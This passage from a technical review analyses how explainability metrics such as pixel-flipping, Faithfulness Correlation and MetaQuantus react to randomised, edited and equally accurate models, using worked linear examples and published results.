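Identical heatmaps would be strange, since the noise altered every pixel. The software may have reused the heatmaps of the clean pictures, or the noise may have had far less effect than intended. We can't tell which from the published scores, but we could by rerunning the test and saving the heatmaps. Until someone does that, the weak reaction to input noise is poor evidence against localisation metrics.

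Real metrics do react to model randomness. When the model was disrupted, 46% to 79% of Relevance Mass Accuracy scores got worse, and the metric's IAC was between 0.63 and 1.00. Pointing-Game has the highest MC in the benchmark, 0.87, in the model test on digits with photographic backgrounds. Part of the reason is that Pointing-Game returns only 0 or 1, so minor noise leaves most of its scores unchanged and its IAC for resilience is 0.97.

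Hedström and colleagues repeated the localisation tests on two transformer networks, Vision Transformer and SWIN, with explanations from Saliency and GradientSHAP. They also added two localisation metrics that count how many of the top-ranked pixels fall inside the mask. Each metric behaved similarly on both transformers and on ResNet-18. Pointing-Game did poorly on all three, and the two added metrics did best by a narrow margin. This may be because a metric that uses many top pixels instead of one has more ways to register a change.

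### Comparing the five categories

With the pixel-flipping error corrected, the average MC over the four datasets and both tests is 0.66 for robustness metrics, 0.65 for randomisation, 0.59 for localisation, 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.56 for complexity. Hedström and colleagues suggest that robustness and randomisation metrics score highest because they already involve some randomness, which may make them more resilient and more reactive. Faithfulness Correlation also involves randomness but has the lowest MC on ImageNet, so this can't be the full explanation.

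The parameter randomisation test disrupts the model as part of its own calculation. In the model test, it therefore compares the explanation of an already disrupted network with that of a randomised version of the same network. The score gets worse if the two explanations are more alike than before. This happened for 72% of the scores on ImageNet but only 39% on digits with photographic backgrounds. IAC was above 0.9 on both, so the scores clearly changed, but there is no obvious reason why two disrupted networks should have more similar explanations than a trained network and a disrupted one.

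Which metric scores best in a category depends partly on the dataset. Pixel-flipping, Sparseness and Local Lipschitz Estimate had a higher average MC than the other metric in their category on all four datasets. On ImageNet, Relevance Mass Accuracy scored higher than Pointing-Game, and the parameter randomisation test scored higher than Random Logit, but both rankings were reversed on the other three datasets.

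Metrics in the same category can also react differently. Sparseness and Complexity both measure conciseness, yet in the model test on digits, 57% of the Sparseness scores got worse, against 16% of the Complexity scores. Hedström and colleagues correlated each metric's four consistency scores with those of the other metrics, and found more similarity within categories than between them, though with a lot of variation. Each correlation uses only those four scores per metric. The scores describe a metric's strengths and weaknesses, which two metrics can share while ranking different explanations best.

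### Scoring an explanation against its reverse

Pixel-flipping reacts more reliably when its score is measured relative to that of the inverse explanation described in the previous section. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this for pixel-flipping and two localisation metrics on clothing and ImageNet, using explanations from Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. The table gives the MC averaged over the input and model tests, with either one random explanation or the inverse as the reference. Relevance Rank Accuracy is one of the two localisation metrics that use the top-ranked pixels.

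| Metric | Clothing, random reference | Clothing, inverse | ImageNet, random reference | ImageNet, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.579 | 0.801 | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.568 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.619 |

Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that pixel-flipping improved most in IEC for reactivity, the share of scores that got worse after disruption. MC is the mean of this score and three others, so its rise of 0.222 on clothing means the four rose by 0.89 in total. Either IEC for reactivity rose from close to 0 to close to 1, or some of the other three improved as well.

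The linear example suggests why the inverse helps. The explanation (3, 6, 1) has a pixel-flipping score of 3.33 and its inverse has 6.67, a gap of 3.33. Suppose a disruption adds 5 to the model's output for every input. The scores rise to 8.33 and 11.67, but the gap is still 3.33. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever is the same for all removal orders and leaves only the effect of the order.

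In a randomised network, the order often makes little difference, so the gap shrinks. The area under a single curve can rise or fall, depending on whether the disruption raises or lowers the output. If the gap nearly always shrinks, the metric would react consistently and so score higher on IEC. Localisation metrics get no similar benefit, because they never query the network and the inverse only rearranges the same heatmap. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report no statistically significant differences for those metrics.

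The gain over ordinary pixel-flipping is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In the original benchmark, pixel-flipping without a reference had an average MC of 0.61 on clothing and 0.70 on ImageNet, both higher than with a random reference. The original benchmark used different explanation methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, subtracting the score of one random explanation adds noise and could well lower the MC.

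A separate experiment adds to the doubts about Faithfulness Correlation. Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored 1,000 random explanations for ImageNet predictions and checked how well each version preserved the original ranking. With ResNet-18, replacing the random reference with the inverse raised the rank correlation by 0.14 for pixel-flipping and by 0.28 for two other faithfulness metrics, but by only 0.007 for Faithfulness Correlation. They attribute the small increase to the metric's instability, since it often gives very different results for the same input. A better reference can't improve the rank correlation much if the explanation's score is mostly noise.

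### Trained and random routing solvers

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared faithfulness scores on trained and randomised networks that plan delivery routes from one depot to 50 customers, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. An encoder turns the problem into lists of numbers, and a decoder then picks the stops one at a time. At each step, an attribution gives every customer a number for how much it influenced the choice.

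The test perturbs the customer with the highest attribution, then records how often the network picks a different stop and how far the log-probability of the original choice drops. Afifi ran it with Gradient attributions on three encoders. The first uses attention, as in a transformer. The second passes information along a graph of the customers. The third adds a mixture of experts to the second, which is a layer that sends each input through only some of its parts.

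| Encoder | Changed choices, trained | Changed choices, random | Ratio | Log-probability drop, trained | Log-probability drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Both measures react to randomisation for all three encoders. Afifi concludes from the lower ratio that part of what the attributions highlight in the attention encoder comes from its architecture rather than training.

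The log-probabilities suggest a different explanation: random weights may leave several stops almost tied, so a tiny change is enough to switch between them. In the trained attention network, the average drop of 6.18 corresponds to dividing the probability by nearly 500, if the logarithms are natural. In the random network, the probability hardly changed on average, yet the network picked a different stop 27% of the time. Perturbing a randomly chosen customer would show how many of the changed choices are related to the attribution. Without that control, the ratio of 1.7 could be due to near-ties as easily as to architecture.

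The study also compares three attribution methods, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on the trained networks. Averaged over all the solvers, they differed by at most 0.02 in how often perturbing the top customer changed the choice, but they disagreed about which constraints mattered. For the attention encoder, Gradient gave about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave more than 40% to delivery times. The near-identical scores may be correct, because the test perturbs whole customers, and methods can agree on the customer while disagreeing on the constraint. The score separates trained networks from random ones, but it would give a practitioner almost no help in choosing between the three methods.

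## Whether a faithfulness score should fall when the model is random

MetaQuantus rates a metric higher if its scores get worse after the model is disrupted. For a faithfulness metric, this assumes that explanations of a disrupted model are less faithful than explanations of the original. But a network with random weights still computes an output from its input, and an explanation can describe that computation correctly.

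### Why a fall seems reasonable

Hedström and colleagues treat a disruption as wiping out the information in the explanation process, and they expect the scores to change a lot. A heatmap of a trained network can show what the network learned about cats, but a random network has learned nothing about them, so it seems suspicious if its heatmap scores just as high.

Another argument is that a faithfulness metric has to depend on the model in some way, because faithfulness is defined as a relation between an explanation and a model. A metric that gave an explanation the same score whatever the model could not be measuring that relation.

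A fall in the score is easiest to defend when the metric has a standard outside the model, as Focus, the mosaic metric from the first section, does. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs should base its "cat" output on the cat photographs, so a correct explanation scores well above 0.5. A random network can't tell cats from dogs, so a correct explanation of it should score about 0.5. Faithfulness metrics have no such standard because they compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour, and randomisation changes both.

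An explanation of a random network can be faithful even though nobody has any use for it. Its uselessness is therefore not a reason for the score to fall, though some people may feel that it is.

### A faithful explanation of a random model

Suppose a trained linear model has the weights (3, 1, 0) and a random one has (−1, 0.5, 2). The input is (1, 1, 1) and removed features are set to zero, so removing a feature lowers the output by that feature's weight. Each model's weights are therefore a perfect explanation of it, and their correlation with the effects of removing features is 1.

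The result is very different if we score the trained model's explanation against the random model. After subtracting the averages, the attributions are (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) and the drops in output are (−1.5, 0, 1.5), which gives

$$r = \frac{-2.5 + 0 - 2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{14}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{2}}} = \frac{-4.5}{\sqrt{21}} \approx -0.98$$

Removing features in pairs gives the same three correlations. So a faithfulness metric has to react when the explanation doesn't match the model, but it doesn't have to react when both change together, as they always do in the MetaQuantus model test.

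This can make an excellent metric look useless. If every explanation method in the test were exact, as the weights are here, Faithfulness Correlation would be 1 before and after any change to the weights. It would score 1 on both parts of noise resilience and 0 on both parts of adversary reactivity, so its MC would be 0.50, the same as for the constant metric that Hedström and colleagues designed to fail.

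A random network still computes an output for the class "cat", and an explanation can be faithful to that output, so keeping the explained class fixed doesn't justify assuming that a faithfulness score should fall when the model is random.

Explanations of deep networks are rarely exact, and randomising the network may well make them less faithful. For instance, a gradient describes the network only very close to the input, so it predicts the effect of removing features poorly when the output changes erratically. A lower score would then be correct. But the drop would depend on the explanation method and the random network, so we can't decide in advance that a good metric must show it.

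### Changing the model and the explanation separately

A better test is to score both explanations on both models. The table shows the results for the linear example with two metrics. As before, a higher Faithfulness Correlation and a lower pixel-flipping area are better.

| Model | Explanation computed from | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel-flipping | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
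| Trained | Trained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | The starting point |
| Trained | Random model | −0.98 | 3.00 | Whether a wrong explanation gets a worse score |
| Random | Trained model | −0.98 | 1.75 | Whether the score depends on the model |
| Random | Random model | 1.00 | −0.25 | How well the method explains the random model |

MetaQuantus compares only the top and bottom rows. In that comparison, Faithfulness Correlation doesn't change, and pixel-flipping changes in the wrong direction. The pixel-flipping area improves from 1.00 to −0.25, although both explanations give the best possible order for removing the features. The improvement comes entirely from the random model's lower outputs.

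The comparison to make is between the two explanations of a single model. Write q(m, e) for the score of explanation e on model m, with T for trained and R for random. If higher is better, the total advantage of a matching explanation is

$$A = \big[q(T,T) - q(T,R)\big] + \big[q(R,R) - q(R,T)\big]$$

A is 1.98 + 1.98 = 3.96 for Faithfulness Correlation and, with the signs reversed, 2 + 2 = 4 for pixel-flipping. A is zero if a metric ignores the model, because q then depends only on the explanation and the two brackets cancel. It is also zero if the metric ignores the explanation, because each bracket is then zero. The metric from the fourth section that returned the network's probability therefore has A = 0, even though its MC is about 0.875.

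The extra scores take little computation, since MetaQuantus already generates both explanations. Hedström shows in her tutorial that Quantus accepts precomputed explanations, so a user can pass it the random model with the trained model's heatmaps. This doesn't work for robustness metrics such as Max-Sensitivity, which compute new explanations as part of the score.

The design also requires that the explanations differ and that the models respond differently when features disappear. A method like Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly change under randomisation, fails the first requirement and would give A close to zero with any metric. In the second section, the models with weights (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, −1) responded similarly enough that the wrong model's explanation still scored 0.99.

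### Reacting for the wrong reason

Pixel-flipping is especially prone to reacting to the model's confidence instead of the explanation. Suppose a trained classifier with ten classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, and removing features in three equal steps lowers it to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The area under this probability curve is 0.33, and a lower area is a better score. A randomised classifier might spread its probability almost evenly, so that "cat" stays at about 0.10 throughout and the area is 0.10. This score is much better, but it carries no information about the explanation, because removing the features in any other order would have given the same area.

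Randomisation can also make a network very confident, but usually of another class. Whenever the predicted label changes, another class has a higher probability than "cat", so the probability of "cat" must start below 0.5. The area may rise or fall if it is computed from the network's raw outputs, which can take any value. Hedström's tutorial turns off the conversion to probabilities, although its example covers only localisation metrics, which don't use the output.

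The score direction, which the Quantus documentation lists among the metric's attributes, determines whether this effect counts for or against pixel-flipping. A lower area is better, so MetaQuantus should reverse the comparison, although Hedström and colleagues name only robustness metrics as an example of this rule.

If the benchmark applied this rule to pixel-flipping, the areas grew for the 86% of ImageNet scores that counted as worse under input noise. This would be surprising, because when noise hides the cat, the "cat" output normally falls and the area shrinks. If the benchmark instead treated larger areas as better, those areas shrank, and the strong reaction may be little more than the confidence effect. The published scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right, but anyone relying on them can check the direction in the benchmark's code and whether the average area rose or fell.

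Scoring each explanation against its inverse, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues do, removes whatever is the same for all removal orders, but not the effect of scale. In the linear example, the gap between the best and worst orders is 2 for both models. If the random weights were a tenth as large, (−0.1, 0.05, 0.2), the random model's gap would shrink to 0.2, although the explanation would still give the best order. Part of the improvement that Eiras-Franco and colleagues found in pixel-flipping's reactivity could therefore come from random networks having flatter outputs. Dividing each gap by the largest gap possible on the same network would correct for this, though on a real image that maximum has to be estimated from a sample of orders.

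The fill value can produce a false reaction too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that failed sanity checks and disagreements between methods often come from choices such as the reference input. A metric that removes features depends on a similar choice, the value that replaces them. Suppose the metric in the linear example replaces feature 1 with the value 2 instead of 0. Removing that feature then changes the output by the same amount as before, but in the opposite direction. The trained model's own explanation now scores −0.84, and the random model's own explanation scores 0.65. Randomisation seems to have made the explanation much more faithful, but only because the metric and the explanation use different definitions of "removed".

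### What a weak reaction can mean

There are several possible reasons besides a bad metric why a faithfulness score might change little when the model is randomised. We can tell most of them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The metric ignores the model | Score the old explanation on the new model | Exactly the same score |
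| The explanation hardly changed | Compare the old and new heatmaps directly | Nearly identical heatmaps |
| The score is at its ceiling | Score a deliberately bad explanation on both models | A much worse score on both |
| The score is at its floor | Score a random explanation on the original model | About the same score as the real explanation |
| The mask is too large | Score a heatmap of equal values with the same mask | Nearly as good a score as the real explanation |
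| The disruption was weak | Remove the same features in both models | Similar changes in output |
| The metric is too noisy | Score the same explanation several times | Differences as large as the supposed reaction |

The linear example shows a ceiling effect. Both explanations already have the best possible score, and the deliberately bad ones score −0.98, so the lack of a reaction does not indicate a problem with the metric. If the bad explanations had also scored close to 1, the metric would be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. A floor effect occurs when the trained network's score is already close to chance, as it was for Integrated Gradients on the cat and dog mosaics.

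The size of the mask limits how far a score can fall. On Relevance Mass Accuracy, a heatmap of equal values scores the mask's share of the picture. Suppose an explanation scores 0.70 and a disruption then spreads its attribution evenly. The score drops to 0.25 if the mask covers a quarter of the picture, but only to 0.64 if it covers 64%, even though the explanation has lost all its information about the object's position in both cases.

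Localisation and complexity metrics always fail the check in the first row because they never query the model. Randomising the model can change their scores only if it changes the explanation. They therefore can't measure faithfulness, though they can still measure where the attribution falls or how concise it is.

Faithfulness Correlation scores can be noisy in practice. Hedström's tutorial scores several explanation methods on ImageNet photographs with a trained ResNet-18. A random explanation gets 0.13, above GradientSHAP (0.12), Saliency (0.11) and GradCAM (0.01). The metric used only ten random subsets of pixels per photograph. The correlation across ten pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33, so differences of this size mean little unless they are averaged over many photographs. The stored results also list identical localisation scores for four of the methods,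 which suggests an error. The ranking is therefore best treated as an illustration.

### Models with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested two faithfulness metrics on language models that had no signal to learn from. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random orderings of punctuation marks, and gave them random labels. They made three such datasets and trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 sequences from each. As intended, the models classified new sequences no better than chance.

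They then explained the models with six attribution methods and recorded which token each method ranked highest. Neither the position nor the type of token was related to the label, so they took an even spread over both to mean an absence of bias. The spread over positions was usually least even for plain Gradient. On the punctuation data with BERT, its distance from an even spread was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other methods were between 0.23 and 0.31.

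The two metrics use the model's probability p for the correct label. Write x for the whole input and r for the highest-ranked token:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the drop when only the top token is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only the top token is removed, so higher is better. On the punctuation data, average sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00, and average comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01. Gradient scored 0.00 on both metrics with both models, and these scores did not reveal its strong bias towards certain positions.

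Kamp and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't detect such biases in models that have failed to learn the task, but that scores near zero could serve as a check on the model itself. Scores of zero on the two metrics also suggest opposite things about the same explanation. A sufficiency of zero normally means that the top token is enough for the prediction, while a comprehensiveness of zero means that the model can do without it. If the output hardly depends on any token, both are true of every token, so no token could score better than another.

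However, the outputs may not have been this flat, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose removing a comma raises the probability of class A by 0.2 and so lowers that of class B by 0.2, and half of the sequences are randomly labelled A and the rest B. If the attribution method picks the comma regardless of the label, the average change in the label's probability is zero, even though the model depends heavily on the comma. Averaging the absolute changes, or using the predicted class instead of the label, would show whether this happened.

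In the reaction test, a score near zero on a model without learned signal does not by itself show that the metric is good. The average can be zero because the explanation is wrong, the model's output barely changes with its input, or opposite effects cancel.

### The blame problem

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Rahnama (2023) describes a more general version of this difficulty. When an explanation does badly in an evaluation, it may be unclear whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Rahnama finds this blame problem in nearly every kind of evaluation, including those that randomise the model or remove features.

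Rahnama notes that neural networks can memorise even random labels. A randomised model may therefore still work in a meaningful way, so researchers would be wrong to blame an explanation for staying the same. The evidence about random labels comes from networks trained on them rather than networks whose weights were replaced. But the objection holds for partly randomised networks, because their trained layers still respond to the same parts of the picture.

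Rahnama's example for feature removal is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. If an explanation marks the bird's body as important, but the network still predicts a bird after the body has been covered, the metric would give the explanation a lower score. Rahnama attributes this to the network's unreliable predictions on altered pictures.

I think this is only partly right. Faithfulness concerns what the model does, so if the network's output doesn't depend on the body, an explanation that gives the body great importance deserves a low score. That doesn't follow if the network is reacting to the artificial patch, or if the head and the body are each enough on their own. The low score can't distinguish these cases.

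Testing a metric adds another suspect. If the score falls on a random model, the cause may be the model, the explanation method or the metric. Rahnama makes an exception for evaluations on interpretable models, where the correct explanation is known. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability P, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_m w_m x_m$$

Some researchers use the weights as the correct answer, but Rahnama prefers the terms $w_m x_m$ because the weights are the same for every input. In the linear example, the weights and these terms are equal because every feature equals 1.

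This exception also applies to random models, because anyone can read the correct terms off their weights. Two logistic regressions, one with the trained weights from before and one with the random weights, can each be explained by its own terms. Faithfulness Correlation, measured on the log-odds, is 1 for both. The pixel-flipping area, measured on the probability, falls from 0.66 for the trained model to 0.44 for the random one. Both explanations are exact and give the best removal order, so the fall comes from the metric's dependence on the level of the output.

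Rahnama cautions that explanation methods that succeed on interpretable models may still fail on the complex models they were made for. Likewise, a metric that passes on logistic regression may fail on a complex model. A failure on logistic regression is more informative, because a metric that misjudges exact explanations of a simple model can hardly be trusted with a complex one.

### Reliability and validity

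Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, and that people could misuse their test or misinterpret its results. They write that a metric's reliability should always be judged in its experimental context.

The warning applies especially to reactivity. Noise resilience fits reliability in the sense of consistency, because a minor perturbation leaves the conditions nearly unchanged. Reactivity is about what should happen when the conditions change, and we can say the score should get worse only if we know that the explanation's true quality got worse. That is a claim about validity, and nobody can verify it for explanations of deep networks.

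The model test can therefore misjudge a metric. Faithfulness Correlation, though valid, would fail it with exact explanations of linear models, while an invalid metric can pass by following the network's confidence. Scoring a mismatched explanation requires a weaker assumption, that a model's own explanation describes it better than one taken from a model that behaves differently. This assumption can still be false if the explanation method is poor, but researchers can guarantee it by using models whose correct explanations they know.

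## Changing the model in a known way instead of at random

Random weights change how a model works, but nobody knows in advance how a good metric should respond. With a controlled change, the correct response can be known. For example, the linear model with weights (3, 2, 1) and input (1, 3, 1) outputs 10. Swapping the weights of features 1 and 3 leaves the output the same, because both features equal 1, but changes the correct terms from (3, 6, 1) to (1, 6, 3). A faithfulness metric should now score the new terms better than the old ones. Faithfulness Correlation does, giving the new terms 1.00 and the old terms 0.68. Pixel-flipping, where lower is better, also does, giving the new terms 3.33 and the old terms 4.00.

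MetaQuantus classifies a change by its effect on the prediction, so it would count this swap as minor. But the model now reaches the same answer for a different reason, which is what an explanation should reveal.

### Giving a language model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, apply the same idea to language models that explain their answers in words. In one example, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. They change one copy of the model so that it treats her as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first. The metric scores both this explanation and the lawyer version on one copy, and it should give a higher score to the one that matches that copy.

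The share of pairs in which it does so is the metric's diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{e},\,\tilde{e}) \in Z} d(\bar{e}, \tilde{e}), \qquad d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(\bar{e}) > F(\tilde{e}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(\bar{e}) = F(\tilde{e}) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(\bar{e}) < F(\tilde{e}) \end{cases}$$

Here F is the metric, ē the matching explanation, ẽ the non-matching one, and Z the set of pairs. A metric that returns random numbers scores 0.5. Earlier work on attributions used random attributions as the unfaithful explanations, but this doesn't work for explanations written in words, because random words don't make an explanation. With edited models, both explanations are sensible sentences.

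There are four tasks:

- FactCheck has yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy has 1,000 items such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" a blank. Both copies know that Paris is in France, but only one believes that it is the capital.
- Object Counting has 1,000 questions, such as how many of apple, dog and grape are fruit. If an edit turns the apple into an animal and the dog into a fruit, the answer is still two.
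- Multi-hop has 200 questions that take several steps, such as whether one person has more children than another.

Of the six metrics, Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer, and CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The other four corrupt the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Early Answering cuts it short, Filler Tokens replaces every character with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. The score for the first three of these is the drop in the answer's probability. For Paraphrasing, it is 1 minus that drop, because rewording shouldn't affect the answer.

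Each cell gives the diagnosticity with Qwen2.5-7B and then with Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
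| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Filler Tokens is the only metric that scores significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Simulatability scores at chance because it nearly always gives the two explanations the same score.

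The Analogy results, including the 0.94 for CC-SHAP, are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. This was almost always true on FactCheck but true less than half the time on Analogy, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well.

### How firm the ranking is

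Filler Tokens' lead depends on several choices, including the scoring rule. In the first version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava used the size of the change in probability and ignored its direction. Filler Tokens then got 0.28 on FactCheck with Gemma instead of 0.89, Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, and they concluded in the abstract that all the metrics often failed to beat chance.

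The new rule works better for Filler Tokens, because if a model becomes more confident when its explanation is removed, the explanation was hardly the reason for the answer. But the rule doesn't suit Paraphrasing. A rise in confidence after rewording now lifts the score above 1, which counts as better than no change, although rewording a faithful explanation shouldn't change confidence in either direction. Paraphrasing's low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence against it.

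For the results in the table, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by putting the new fact into the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. They also tried MEMIT, a method that edits the weights, on Qwen. With MEMIT, the Filler Tokens score fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on FactCheck and from 0.63 to 0.50 on Object Counting. The weight edits often failed on FactCheck, which may explain the drop there, but on Object Counting they worked better than the prompt edits. Zaman and Srivastava find no significant difference between the two editing methods outside FactCheck, but a score of 0.50 on Object Counting is still no evidence that the metric works on that task.

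The Filler Tokens metric may partly measure agreement with the prompt. In one variant, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single group of three symbols. The corrupted text is the same for both explanations, so the explanation that leaves the model more confident of its answer gets the better score. If the prompt calls Rihanna a researcher, an explanation that repeats this will probably leave the model more confident than one that contradicts it, whatever the model's reason for answering "no". This variant had a higher diagnosticity than the original on every task except Object Counting, where the two were about the same.

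The results also depend on how the explanations are produced. Zaman and Srivastava generated them from the edits so that they would name the edited fact. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the four tasks. Those explanations often left out the edited fact on Analogy and Object Counting, so the label "faithful" was less certain on those two tasks. Scores also vary by model. On FactCheck, Filler Tokens scored 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.58 with its instruction-tuned version.

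This test works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied by someone else. That excludes metrics that alter the input and ask the model for a new explanation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) discuss a related test, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. They warn against relying on such tests alone, because leaving out the hint doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. They recommend also using corruption-based metrics, which include Filler Tokens.

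### Changing the function by degrees

A single edit allows one comparison, between the original model and the edited one. Changing a model by degrees also shows whether larger changes in its function go with larger changes in its explanation. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) builds a faithfulness metric, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), around this kind of alignment. Unlike MetaQuantus, GEF needs no threshold.

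Their main criticism of existing metrics is that most measure distance without accounting for the geometry a model has learned or the non-linear way it turns inputs into outputs. For example, suppose a classifier converts its raw output into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve. If the raw output rises by 1, a probability of 0.50 increases to 0.73, but a probability of 0.990 increases only to 0.996. GEF therefore uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to compare changes.

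Hedström, Bommer and colleagues ran GEF on text, images and tables. They compared many kinds of explanation, including local linear approximations, pictures of what a network's units respond to, explanations written by language models, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Few other faithfulness metrics apply to so many kinds.

The basic idea also works without the geometry. If the weights of the linear model move from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 3) in four equal steps, the effects of removing features 1 and 3 each change by half a point per step, and the correct attributions change by exactly the same amounts. An edge detector would return the same map at every step. A random mask would change at every step, but its changes would be no larger for a large change in the function than for a small one, so it would not do well here, although it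 does well in the parameter randomisation test.

GEF scores explanations, so it needs testing like any other metric. But graded changes can also test a metric directly. If we keep the old explanation (3, 6, 1) while the weights move, its score should get steadily worse:

| Weights | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 3.33 |
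| (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 0.98 | 3.50 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.92 | 3.67 |
| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 0.81 | 3.83 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.68 | 4.00 |

Both metrics pass, and the output is 10 in every row, so changes in the output level can't explain the changes in their scores. Pixel-flipping gets worse by the same amount at each step, while Faithfulness Correlation barely changes at the first step. If a test made only one small change, Faithfulness Correlation could wrongly appear insensitive.

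### Models that are equally accurate

Researchers can sometimes get two models that work differently without altering either one. Training often produces many models that have about the same error but rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, use such models to test explanation methods. Metamorphic testing is a method from software engineering for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Testers check whether the program's outputs are related to each other in the way they should be.

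Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict house prices in California from 8 features, and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine from 11. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses, all of them boosted trees, and 27 for wine, all boosted trees or forests. They explained the models with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Then they shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, on 50 test inputs per dataset, and computed five scores:

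- The Faithfulness Score is the share of inputs where shifting the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one. A second version correlates the ranking of all features with the ranking of their effects.
- Rashomon Explanation Agreement takes pairs of models with the same top feature. It is the share of pairs in which shifting that feature moves both predictions in the same direction.
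- Divergence Consistency takes pairs with different top features. It is the share in which each model responds more to its own top feature than to the other model's.
- The Explanation Fragility Index is the share of supposedly irrelevant features that still change the prediction or the explanation noticeably.
- The Proportionality Score is the share of inputs where the effects of the top two features have roughly the same ratio as their attributions.

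The table gives the share of failures, except in the row for the rank correlation.

| Score | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Score | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Rashomon Explanation Agreement | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Divergence Consistency | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
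| Explanation Fragility Index | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportionality Score | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The most striking failures are on Divergence Consistency, where each pair has to pass two comparisons. If both were independent coin tosses, 75% of pairs would fail. Spieker and colleagues also find that SHAP's result is close to that of random attributions. When SHAP's top features differ between two of these models, the models usually don't differ in the way those features imply. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences in top features often come from the explanation method.

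Disagreements were rare. SHAP gave different top features in 10% to 12% of pairs, and LIME did so in 3% of pairs for houses and under 1% for wine. If Divergence Consistency counted every pair, including those that agree, LIME would get a perfect score on wine because its top features almost never differed. Spieker and colleagues therefore report how often each relation applies. They leave open whether one feature really dominates, as LIME's explanations suggest, or whether LIME hides real differences between the models.

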